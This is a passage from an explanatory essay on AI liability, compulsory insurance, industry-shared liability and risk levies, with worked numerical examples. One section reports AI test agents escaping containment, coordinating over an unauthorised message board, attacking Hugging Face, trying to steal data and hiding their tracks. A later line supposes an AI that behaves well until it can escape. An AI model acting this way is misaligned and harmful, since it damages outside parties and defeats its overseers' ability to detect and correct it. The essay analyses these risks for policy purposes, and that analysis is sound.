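Weil thinks tort law should be the centrepiece of AI governance. He contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax works well because a tonne of carbon does about the same damage wherever it comes from, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He expects it to be hard to say in advance how much risk a given AI training run adds, but easier to trace an accident to a particular system afterwards.

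Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a subsidiary role, filling the gap until Congress passes proper regulation and supporting that regulation afterwards. They see real advantages in lawsuits, because courts can judge each case on its facts when technology changes quickly, and an industry finds it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation.

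One disagreement is about how quickly liability can work. A tort case can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle without creating a precedent. Weil answers that a legislature can impose strict liability by statute, so that developers know the rule before anyone sues. The expectation of paying then changes their behaviour. This avoids much of the delay, because nobody would have to wait for courts to define reasonable care for a frontier model, but disputes about causation and misuse would remain.

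Critics of liability doubt that a jury can assess technical risks. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same judgement earlier and with less information, whereas a jury knows that a particular system failed and how. This is a good argument for small harms, but it is weaker if the first failure is a catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that the developer pays for a model's outside harm without collecting its outside benefits. Suppose that a company has a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It can sell the model to everyone or only to organisations it has checked. With invented figures:

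| | Sell to everyone | Sell to checked customers | Don't sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | $20m | $15m | $0 |
| Benefit to outsiders from safer software | $100m | $80m | $0 |
| Harm from attacks | $60m | $10m | $0 |
| Net gain to society | $60m | $85m | $0 |
| Developer's result under strict liability | −$40m | $5m | $0 |

If the developer can't check its customers, strict liability keeps a useful model off the market, while negligence lets the developer sell it without paying for the harm, as long as it took reasonable care. If the developer can check them, strict liability leads it to the best choice. Negligence leads to the same choice only if a court would treat selling to everyone as careless, because otherwise the developer earns $5 million more by doing so. Weil expects developers to find many ways like this to reduce risk without giving up much of the benefit. Where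 they can't, the subsidies he favours would require the government to know roughly how large the outside benefits are.

Neither kind of liability solves the problem that worries Ramakrishnan most, which is that society depends on AI developers to discover what their models might do, but lawsuits penalise them for recording what they find. In the example with two developers, suppose the first publishes a study showing how victims could recognise an attack by its model. If this raises the share of harm it pays for from 15% to 40%, its expected damages rise by $25 million. Under negligence, the study would also help prove that the danger was foreseeable.

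Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to investigate risks privately, because it pays for harm whether or not it knew about the risk. But the developer has no reason to share the results. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts must make sure that developers investigate their models properly, whatever the liability rule. I would add that this also makes liability more effective, because at 40% the $20 million precaution in the example becomes worth buying.

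Liability does not cover some harms. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI interference in an election. Nobody could sue a company, either, for publishing a model that helps its competitors catch up and so leads another laboratory to rush out an unsafe system. Liability is also hard to enforce against governments, which can claim immunity, or against a foreign developer with no assets in the country where the harm occurs.

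### When models under test attacked other companies

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems, including government websites. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported on July 21 that its own agents had carried out the attack after escaping from a supposedly isolated test environment. An investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried out the attack. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the agents tried to steal data and cover their tracks.

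This is nearly an ideal case for liability on Shavell's four points. OpenAI was much better placed than any regulator to know how its test environment worked. The victim was a company that could hire lawyers and knew whom to blame. OpenAI could surely afford the damages for an attack on this scale, and one lawsuit would cost less than having officials inspect every test at every laboratory.

Yet it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to pay under existing American law. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a very similar case, in which a computer worm written by a model escapes from a test environment, and thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence. But their worm damaged property on millions of machines, whereas a company that has to investigate a break-in and replace its passwords suffers mainly financial loss, for which the duty of care is narrow.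 Even if OpenAI owed a duty, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's containment was worse than reasonable care required, when several of OpenAI's competitors' models were escaping too. If Hugging Face claimed products liability, OpenAI could object that it was testing the agents, not selling them.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when no person told the agent to attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be legally responsible.

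The incident supports Weil's view that developers should pay for such harm regardless of how careful they were. It also supports Ramakrishnan's point that products liability would not cover accidents inside a laboratory. It is weak evidence about whether liability deters companies, since a company that expects to win in court has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

Making the developer pay for all the harm might not have changed much either. Suppose an escape of this kind costs its victim $5 million and a better test environment would prevent two escapes a year. A developer that pays for all the harm would spend up to $10 million a year on the improvement. That is the right amount if no escape could do more damage, but the next group of agents could be much larger. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project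 told senators that companies will run swarms hundreds of times the size of this one. Weil would add punitive damages when a small accident reveals the risk of a much bigger one. Van der Merwe and colleagues would have someone check the containment before the test begins.

Liability also depended on OpenAI identifying itself. If the company had said nothing and the agents had succeeded in covering their tracks, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue. On October 9 a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but it didn't specify any penalty for staying silent (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

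### The law in late 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law will keep AI safer than new rules would. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to do so, and that few precedents show who pays when an AI agent goes wrong. The agent's developer and the business using it can each blame the other. A California statute now bars defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously.

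Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap. The table compares them with the European Union's new directive.

| | When a developer would pay | Would it cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US bill, 2025) | Its system had a defective design, lacked a warning, broke a warranty or was unreasonably dangerous | Unclear, because the agents were not on sale |
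| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate, announced October 2026) | It knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Yes, if the containment was not reasonable |
| CLAIM Act (US House, discussion draft of October 2026) | Its agent caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Probably |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Its product was defective and hurt a person or damaged private property or data | No |

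The Senate proposal, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law so that developers and operators face both damages and criminal penalties. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The standard for developers is close to ordinary negligence. Before the senators announced the bill, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the planned standard for developers as reckless design, which is harder to prove than negligence.

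Developers would be liable for what they should have known, so they couldn't protect themselves by not testing whether an agent can hack. But they would still have an incentive to keep their test results private. Prison sentences for executives, a possibility Murphy has raised, would strengthen that incentive, though they could also deter executives who don't fear a fine their company will pay.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) goes further. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, so it is aimed at the bystanders whom the market protects least. Stanciuc reports that reasonable care would be no defence, so a victim like Hugging Face would not have to argue about how good OpenAI's containment should have been.

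Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed something in between at the Senate hearing on September 30. Anyone who suffers losses from a cyberattack by an AI agent could sue the agent's developer or the business that deployed it, but strict liability would apply only to serious injury or death. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would limit strict liability to catastrophes. Either limit would leave most break-ins under weaker rules, even though strict liability works best for small, traceable accidents.

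The AI LEAD Act would apply products liability to AI systems and let victims and federal and state attorneys general sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The act would settle whether AI is a product, but victims would usually still have to show that something was wrong with it.

The EU has taken a similar approach, with rules that directly address the low payment rate. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect however careful it was, but a product counts as defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this too difficult to prove and the victim has shown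 that it is likely.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for products on the market. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and created a presumption that a developer's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by an escaped agent therefore still has to rely on national law and, in most cases, prove that the developer was at fault.

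## Harm larger than the developer can pay

OpenAI could easily afford the damages for a break-in at Hugging Face, but a company whose model helped terrorists start a pandemic probably could not pay for the deaths, however clear the case against it. A company that can't pay all the damages it owes is called *judgment-proof*, and the damages beyond what it can pay do nothing to deter it.

### Why uncollectable damages don't deter

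Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping terrorists cause a pandemic that does $100 billion of harm. Better safeguards against biological misuse would cost $300 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. They would avert $500 million of expected harm, a net benefit to society of $200 million. But the developer has only $20 billion. Even if a court held it liable for all the harm, it couldn't lose more than that, so the safeguards would reduce its expected loss by only $100 million and it wouldn't buy them.

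*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises with assets. In the pandemic example, the safeguards reduce the developer's expected loss by 0.5% of its assets, so it buys them only if it has more than $60 billion.

A negligence rule can give developers with less money a reason to buy the safeguards, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would treat the safeguards as reasonable care, buying them removes the whole 1% chance of losing everything, which makes them worth buying for any developer with more than $30 billion.

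| Developer's assets | Saved by the $300m safeguards under strict liability | Saved under negligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $100m | $200m | No safeguards under either rule |
| $40bn | $200m | $400m | Safeguards under negligence only |
| $100bn | $500m | $1,000m | Safeguards under both rules |

Developers with limited assets also release models that they should withhold. Even with the safeguards, the pandemic risk costs society $800 million ($300 million for the safeguards plus $500 million in remaining expected harm). A developer with $20 billion can skip the safeguards and expect to lose $200 million, so it will release a model worth only $250 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

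However, the possibility of bankruptcy also gives a company some reason to spend more on safeguards. If it goes bankrupt, its victims would have taken that money anyway, so safeguards effectively cost it slightly less than it spends on them. This hardly matters for rare catastrophes. A 0.5% chance of bankruptcy takes $1.5 million off the $300 million cost.

### What AI developers have to lose

A pandemic that cost $100 billion would be a small one. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Gil Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

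*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers which AI companies could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Both have grown a great deal since, but no developer could pay for the harm from a pandemic as severe as covid.

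Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, doubts that this is the industry's main problem. Shavell's model counts only what a company owns today and leaves out its future profits and everything its managers value besides money. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

If investors value a company at $300 billion for its expected profits, but it has only $20 billion of assets that anyone could seize, its owners have $300 billion to lose, and the prospect of a $100 billion judgment would frighten them. The victims might collect far less than that. Much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, who can leave for a competitor the next day, partly because California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. So a successful developer may be well deterred and still unable to compensate its victims fully.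 Deterrence is weaker for a developer that is already failing or never had much to lose.

### Evidence from polluters and oil drillers

Companies can also limit what they can lose by moving dangerous work into a small separate firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in industries where workers fall ill long after their exposure to a hazard, which gives a firm time to disappear before anyone sues. They used regressions to study how small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a later account of the work, they link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

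That is suggestive, but new firms can enter a hazardous industry after liability rises even if all of them could pay for the harm they cause, because prices and costs have changed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states that adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe, and the effects varied by firm size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but there were not necessarily more of them.

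A 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, provides a cleaner test. Under the federal Superfund law, polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some regional appeals courts had made parent companies pay the cleanup costs of insolvent subsidiaries that they controlled or could have controlled. The Supreme Court limited this to parents that directly operated the polluting facility. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) compares plants in the regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where courts already applied the narrower rule. Its data cover 6,953 parent companies and allow comparisons between plants with the same parent and between plants that used the same chemicals.

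Over the next five years, the plants with newly protected parents put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer production changes that reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, so the extra pollution came from taking less care rather than producing more. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts. Investors seem to have understood the ruling's value, because the shares of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the court hearing.

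The same study shows how little victims may recover. The US government brought cleanup claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

A government could extend liability to whoever controls a risky company and has money of their own, as Shavell suggests. For AI, that might mean a large investor in a small laboratory. But an investor could avoid liability by staying out of the laboratory's decisions, and would then have less chance to insist on safeguards.

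A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas driller to obtain a bond or similar security, so that someone else would pay if the driller went out of business and left its wells unplugged. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the premiums depended on a driller's finances and safety record. The amount required could be large for a small driller. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* puts it at $25,000 for a driller with up to ten wells, and a fifth of the state's drillers took in less than about $27,000 a year.

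The rule reached each driller when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when it would apply to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure the effect on production, and found that most of what the small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. The details are in Boomhower's *Online Appendix*:

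| Outcome in Texas | Change with the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Drillers leaving the industry in the year the rule arrived | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of drillers | Down about 5% |
| Abandoned wells per site, among drillers that closed | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per site | Down 25% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% measured against Louisiana |

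Among the smallest fifth of drillers, 28% left that year, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7%. The fall in blowouts is the least certain result, because the data cover whole states and can't be matched to individual drillers.

Bankruptcy clearly weakens deterrence, but we can't tell from these studies how much it does so for AI. Alphabet is more like a large Texas driller, whose record hardly changed, while a start-up that copies someone else's model is more like a small one. Sellers of bonds could also look at a driller's past, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics.

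### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

The simplest fix is to let a company develop dangerous models only if it has enough assets to pay for the harm they could cause. In the pandemic example, a minimum of $60 billion in assets would make the safeguards worth buying under strict liability, although the victims would still be $40 billion short of full compensation.

Shavell objects that such a rule shuts out companies that could pay for the risk they create. With the safeguards, the model's expected harm is $500 million. A developer with $20 billion might be willing to pay that much for permission to release a very valuable model, but the rule would exclude it and leave the market to a few very large companies.

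Compulsory insurance lets the smaller developer enter the market. A fair premium for a $100 billion policy would be $1 billion without the safeguards and $500 million with them, so the developer would spend $300 million on safeguards to save $500 million in premiums. It would not buy the policy voluntarily, because without the safeguards it would pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. Four-fifths of the cover would protect victims from losses that the developer would not otherwise bear.

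However, the premium has to depend on the developer's safeguards. If the insurer can't tell whether a developer has them, a fully insured developer pays the same premium either way and loses nothing in an accident. Shavell shows that it then takes no care at all, whereas without insurance it would at least have its own assets at risk. Insurers find it easier to check equipment than behaviour. An insurer could confirm that a developer has installed a misuse filter, but would struggle to tell how carefully the staff follow up its alerts.

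Nobody sells a $100 billion policy either. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil puts the largest existing policies at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. If a law required the developer to add $20 billion of cover to its own $20 billion, the safeguards would save $200 million under strict liability, which is still too little. Under negligence they would save $400 million, which is enough if the court and the insurer both know what reasonable care requires.

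Even the sums required for ordinary hazards tend to be too low. Plugging an oil or gas well is a routine job with a known price, yet *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the bonds required for these wells fell short of the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of 13 American states.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurers to help improve safety as well as pay claims. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates vehicles for crash protection. An AI insurer could likewise fund safety research that no single developer finds worth funding. Trout would therefore limit compulsory cover to catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. Under this proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. Sceptics point to insurers that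 underpriced risks to win customers, or that taught clients to tick boxes and hide information. A single insurer would have less reason to underprice, but developers who owned it might still prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

### Sharing the bill across the industry

The American nuclear industry has faced the same problem since the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance for its own reactors. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to the rest, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The Act caps their total liability, and Congress decides how to deal with any harm above the cap.

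Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes nuclear power as a precedent for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against that liability. The liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer and not against anyone else in the supply chain. Trout intends this to supplement regulation rather than replace it.

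A cap on liability makes the industry insurable but leaves the judgment-proof problem in place for harm above the cap. If the cap in the pandemic example were $40 billion, the developer would not be liable for the other $60 billion, so liability would give it no reason to prevent that part of the harm. AI also has fewer companies to share a loss than the nuclear industry has reactors, and engineers can model how a reactor fails much better than anyone can model how a criminal will use a chatbot.

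Gil Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. The proposal has no built-in cap. A formula based on factors such as compute, model size and AI revenue would set each developer's share. The proposal is based on the state funds through which insurance companies cover the policies of a failed insurer.

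Suppose the developer in the pandemic example has four equally risky rivals with $20 billion each. A pandemic would now cost each of the five $20 billion, and the full $100 billion would be available to victims. The developer still gains only $100 million from the safeguards, so it has no more reason to buy them. But each rival also gains $100 million from them. If each rival contributes $60 million, the developer pays the remaining $60 million and all five have a net gain of $40 million.

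Such a deal requires the rivals to know what the developer's safeguards are and to trust it with their money, and each would prefer to let the other three pay. Gil Friedman would give them an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that they could negotiate. He expects them to audit one another and share safety techniques that they now have little reason to share. This might work for five large laboratories that know each other well. It is less clear how they would police a small company that had copied one of their models, although they would have to pay for its accidents. They would also have a reason to keep such companies out of the market, even if those companies were not dangerous.

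The formula also gives developers only a weak incentive to improve safety. Buying better safeguards doesn't reduce a developer's compute use or revenue, so its share of the bill stays the same.

Gil Friedman would normally make the liable developer spend everything it has before the other developers pay anything, because otherwise it could take risks at their expense. But if it collapsed, its talented staff and valuable models might go to a less careful buyer. The government could instead require the others to contribute once damages reach a fixed sum, and treat their payments as a loan to the liable company. Either way, a pandemic that caused $16 trillion in damage would bankrupt all the contributors. The scheme also applies only after a court has found someone liable, so victims would still face every difficulty in proving their case.

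### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, from smaller incidents that could have been much worse. If a criminal used a model to make a pathogen that infected 40 people and then died out, the victims would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages for the pandemic that the developer risked. The court would calculate the punitive damages by dividing the expected uncollectable harm by the chance of a warning incident like this one. On average, the developer would then pay for the whole risk.

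With the safeguards in place, the expected harm in the pandemic example is $500 million. The pandemic is too large to insure, so Weil's scheme would charge the developer for all of this harm through punitive damages. If the chance of a warning incident is 2%, the award has to be $25 billion, which is more than the developer owns. The developer could pay the required award only if the chance were at least 2.5%.

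An award that is too big to collect in full can still make safeguards worth buying if they also make a warning incident less likely. Suppose they halve the chance of one, from 4% to 2%. They then save the developer 2% of its $20 billion, or $400 million, on top of the $100 million they save by making the pandemic less likely, and that is enough to make them worth buying. But if the chance of a warning incident is 2% with or without the safeguards, they save only the $100 million. The safeguards would reduce the correct award from $50 billion to $25 billion, but the developer would lose $20 billion in either case.

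Weil anticipates part of this and would increase damages most for accidents that precautions against harm too large for the developer to pay would also prevent. A court would have to identify those accidents. If it got this wrong, a developer could benefit from fixing the small failures that draw attention to a deeper flaw without fixing the flaw itself.

Weil also thinks juries don't have to calculate the risk accurately, as long as their estimates are right on average. This is true only if the developer can pay even the awards that are too high. If the right award is $20 billion and juries are equally likely to say $10 billion or $30 billion, a developer with $20 billion pays $15 billion on average, because it can't pay the last $10 billion of the larger award.

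For the worst risks, the award can be more than the developer can pay even if a warning is certain. In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second.

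American law is a further obstacle. It requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and limits their size relative to the compensation. If the 40 infections did $50 million of harm, a $25 billion award would be 500 times that.

Some catastrophes may come without a warning incident. This weakens the scheme mainly when everyone knows in advance that a warning is unlikely. If a warning was likely but doesn't occur, the developer will still have chosen its safeguards while fearing one. If the chance of a warning is only 0.1%, the award would have to be $500 billion to match $500 million of expected harm. A developer that can pay only $20 billion would expect to lose just $20 million. If there is no chance of a warning, the scheme adds nothing, and the developer first pays after the pandemic, when the victims divide up its $20 billion. Loss of control would be such a case if the AI system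 behaved well until it could escape.

### Research aimed at the worst risks

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study products that work partly without a human, such as self-driving vehicles. The AI can cause ordinary accidents, and it may also pose a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society, even if it discourages research, because it deters them from giving the AI too much autonomy.

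If research makes the AI safer in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead companies to choose both the right amount of autonomy and a good balance of research. But liability can't achieve full efficiency when research targets only the extreme risk. Chen and Hua add, in the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case.

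The near-miss example suggests why. Extra damages for ordinary accidents reward a developer for reducing those accidents, so they encourage research on preventing pandemics only to the extent that it also reduces them. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, won't stop a chatbot from giving bad tax advice. AI companies do plenty of this specialised safety work as well as work that reduces ordinary accidents and catastrophes together, and the specialised work is probably more important for biological weapons.

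A regulator can order the $300 million safeguards, and the developer's $20 billion limit then doesn't matter as long as the developer can afford them. Shavell favours direct regulation in such cases but notes that the regulator must know what to require. A developer that obeys pays nothing for the $500 million of expected harm that remains, so it may still release a model that isn't worth the risk. Charging the developer for that harm in advance would solve this problem, if the government can estimate the amount.

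## Levies on expected risk

A government can charge the developer in the pandemic example before anything goes wrong. The levy would equal the fair premium for full insurance, which is $1 billion without the safeguards and $500 million with them. The developer would therefore buy the safeguards, and would release the model only if the model were worth more than $800 million, its full cost to society.

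Liability didn't achieve this because the developer had only $20 billion to lose. Under a levy, the developer pays for the expected harm rather than the actual harm, while it still has the money. If it can't raise the $500 million levy, it can't release the model. Unlike insurance, a levy doesn't require anyone to be able to pay out $100 billion.

A levy also doesn't require a victim or a lawsuit. If a chatbot leads to $100 million of extra fraud a year and victims recover only 15% of that, the government can still charge for the whole $100 million. It has to estimate the total, but it doesn't have to identify which victims would have kept their money without the chatbot.

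A levy does little for the victims, though. Even if the government saved all $500 million for them, it would cover only 0.5% of the damage from the pandemic.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety issues within a set period. Unlike with a levy, the developer loses the money only if something goes wrong, so a deposit is closer to liability with the damages collected in advance. A $20 billion deposit that the developer lost only after a pandemic would make the safeguards worth $100 million to it, no more than strict liability does. A deposit would work better if the developer could also lose it over smaller incidents that the same safeguards prevent.

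### What to charge for

The levy in the pandemic example depends on an estimate of expected harm. Governments may prefer to base the charge on something they can measure, such as training compute, but a poorly chosen measure can be worse than no charge.

Suppose two models use the same amount of compute. Model A would earn $300 million and cause $400 million of expected harm to outsiders. Model B would earn $100 million and cause $40 million of expected harm. The government charges $220 million, the average of the two harms, for that amount of compute.

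| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before any levy | $300m | $100m |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $400m | $40m |
| Net gain to society | −$100m | $60m |
| Developer's result under the compute levy | $80m, so it releases | −$120m, so it doesn't |
| Developer's result under a true risk levy | −$100m, so it doesn't release | $60m, so it releases |

The compute levy stops the useful model but not the harmful one, so society loses $100 million. Without a levy, both developers would release their models and society would lose $40 million.

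No rate would stop A but allow B, because a flat charge stops the least profitable models first. Both models go ahead if the charge is below $100 million, only A does if it is between $100 million and $300 million, and neither does if it is above $300 million. This problem matters for AI because the abilities that make a model dangerous often make it valuable too.

A compute levy also gives A's developer no reason to make the model safer, because safeguards would add to its costs without reducing the levy. Suppose $50 million of safeguards would halve A's expected harm to $200 million. Under the risk levy, the developer would buy them, pay a $200 million levy and still earn $50 million, and society would gain $50 million as well.

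Other bases reward other things:

| Charge on | How a developer can pay less | What the charge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Train smaller models or use more efficient methods | Safeguards, and what the model can do |
| Tokens | Have the model read and write less | Danger that doesn't depend on the volume of use |
| Users | Release the model to fewer people | Differences between users |
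| Assessed risk | Improve whatever the assessors measure | Dangers they don't test for |

Taxes on use can push developers towards more dangerous models. Zvi criticises a proposal for a fixed tax on each API call, which is a request that one program sends to an AI model. Developers would try to get more out of every call, and the easiest way would be to train the most powerful model possible. A tax on tokens avoids this problem because longer calls are taxed more. But it also taxes some safety measures, such as using a second model to check the first one's answers, which takes extra tokens.

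The best stage to charge depends on how the harm arises. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen, favours charging close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers can switch to something less harmful. It favours charging for development when the harm is hard to reverse, as with a powerful model that anyone can get without safeguards. A token tax on such a model would collect little from people who run it on their own computers.

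Any charge on compute also leaves developers with less money for safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which giving developers more resources can improve safety when there are only a few competitors, because they can spend more on safety while making their models more capable.

An assessed risk score avoids many of these problems, but assessors would probably have to sort models into a few classes. Suppose one class covers expected harm from $20 million to $60 million and every model in it is charged $40 million. A developer would release a model with $50 million of profit and $60 million of expected harm, but not one with $30 million of profit and $20 million of expected harm. Developers would also save nothing on the levy by making a model safer unless the improvement moved it into a lower class. These mistakes are much smaller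 than those of the compute levy.

### Tax proposals for safer AI

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), legal scholars Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose mostly rewarding safety rather than charging for risk. They say that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They worry that American politicians will reject any rule that seems to help China. They expect less resistance to tax incentives, because these can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

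One proposal combines a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers to buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), compares the customer incentive to tax breaks for energy-efficient products. The draft also includes tax surcharges that rise with the danger, the part of the plan closest to a risk levy.

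A credit can lead a developer to buy the right level of safeguards without correcting its decision to release. In the pandemic example, strict liability leaves the developer with expected losses of $200 million, or $100 million with safeguards. The safeguards cost $300 million, so it won't buy them. If an 80% credit reduces its share of that cost to $60 million, it buys them, and its total expected cost falls from $200 million to $160 million. The credit therefore makes the developer more willing to release a model that costs society $800 million.

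Taking back tax benefits would help only up to the amount the developer had received. The surcharges could exceed that amount, but the government would then need to estimate the risk.

Companies may also relabel ordinary research to get the credit. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. The 2025 draft calls the problem "safety-washing" and suggests that the Internal Revenue Service could use its experience with research credits, require detailed records and rely on industry benchmarks. That might show whether a company did the research, but tax officials would find it much harder to judge whether it reduced any risk.

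Sebastian Mallaby has proposed a "risk tax" on AI in *Foreign Affairs*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Mallaby thinks that governments have to encourage innovation, prevent a national security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public, and that piecemeal measures aren't enough. A tax on risk suits the first two aims better than a tax on all AI, because developers of low-risk models would pay little and go ahead.

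Faivre and Cen see taxation as a complement to other rules. One practical advantage is that governments already have tax collectors and auditors. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax bills by a simple majority through the budget reconciliation procedure, while most other laws need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

### Changing behaviour or raising money

Most AI taxes that politicians and companies discuss have little to do with danger. City AM's *OpenAI calls for 'tax on automated labour'* reports that OpenAI wants governments to rely less on income and payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital, including automated labour. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) describes a tax on computing power to offset job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia's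 lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use.

A tax meant to raise money works best if people change their behaviour as little as possible. A risk levy is meant to change behaviour, so it may raise very little. The two models show how far apart the aims can be:

| | Models released | Revenue | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | A and B | $0 | −$40m |
| 50% tax on profits | A and B | $200m | −$40m |
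| $220m compute levy | A | $220m | −$100m |
| Risk levy | B | $40m | $60m |

The profits tax halves what each developer earns but leaves both models worth releasing, so it prevents no harm. It raises five times as much money as the risk levy and could be a good way to fund help for people who lose their jobs. A government could use both. But a government that depends on money from a risk levy would have a reason to keep risky models on the market.

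A small levy could nevertheless pay for much better oversight. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at most $10 million for 2026, according to Faivre and Cen, so the $40 million from model B would be at least four times that amount. American tobacco companies already help pay for their own regulation through fees. But Congress could spend the levy's revenue on something else unless the law reserves it for oversight.

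The Reason Foundation argues in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* that taxing compute could slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. This is a good objection to the flat levy in the example, because that levy keeps the useful model B off the market. It is weaker against a risk levy, unless assessors greatly overestimate the danger.

### How American banks pay for risk

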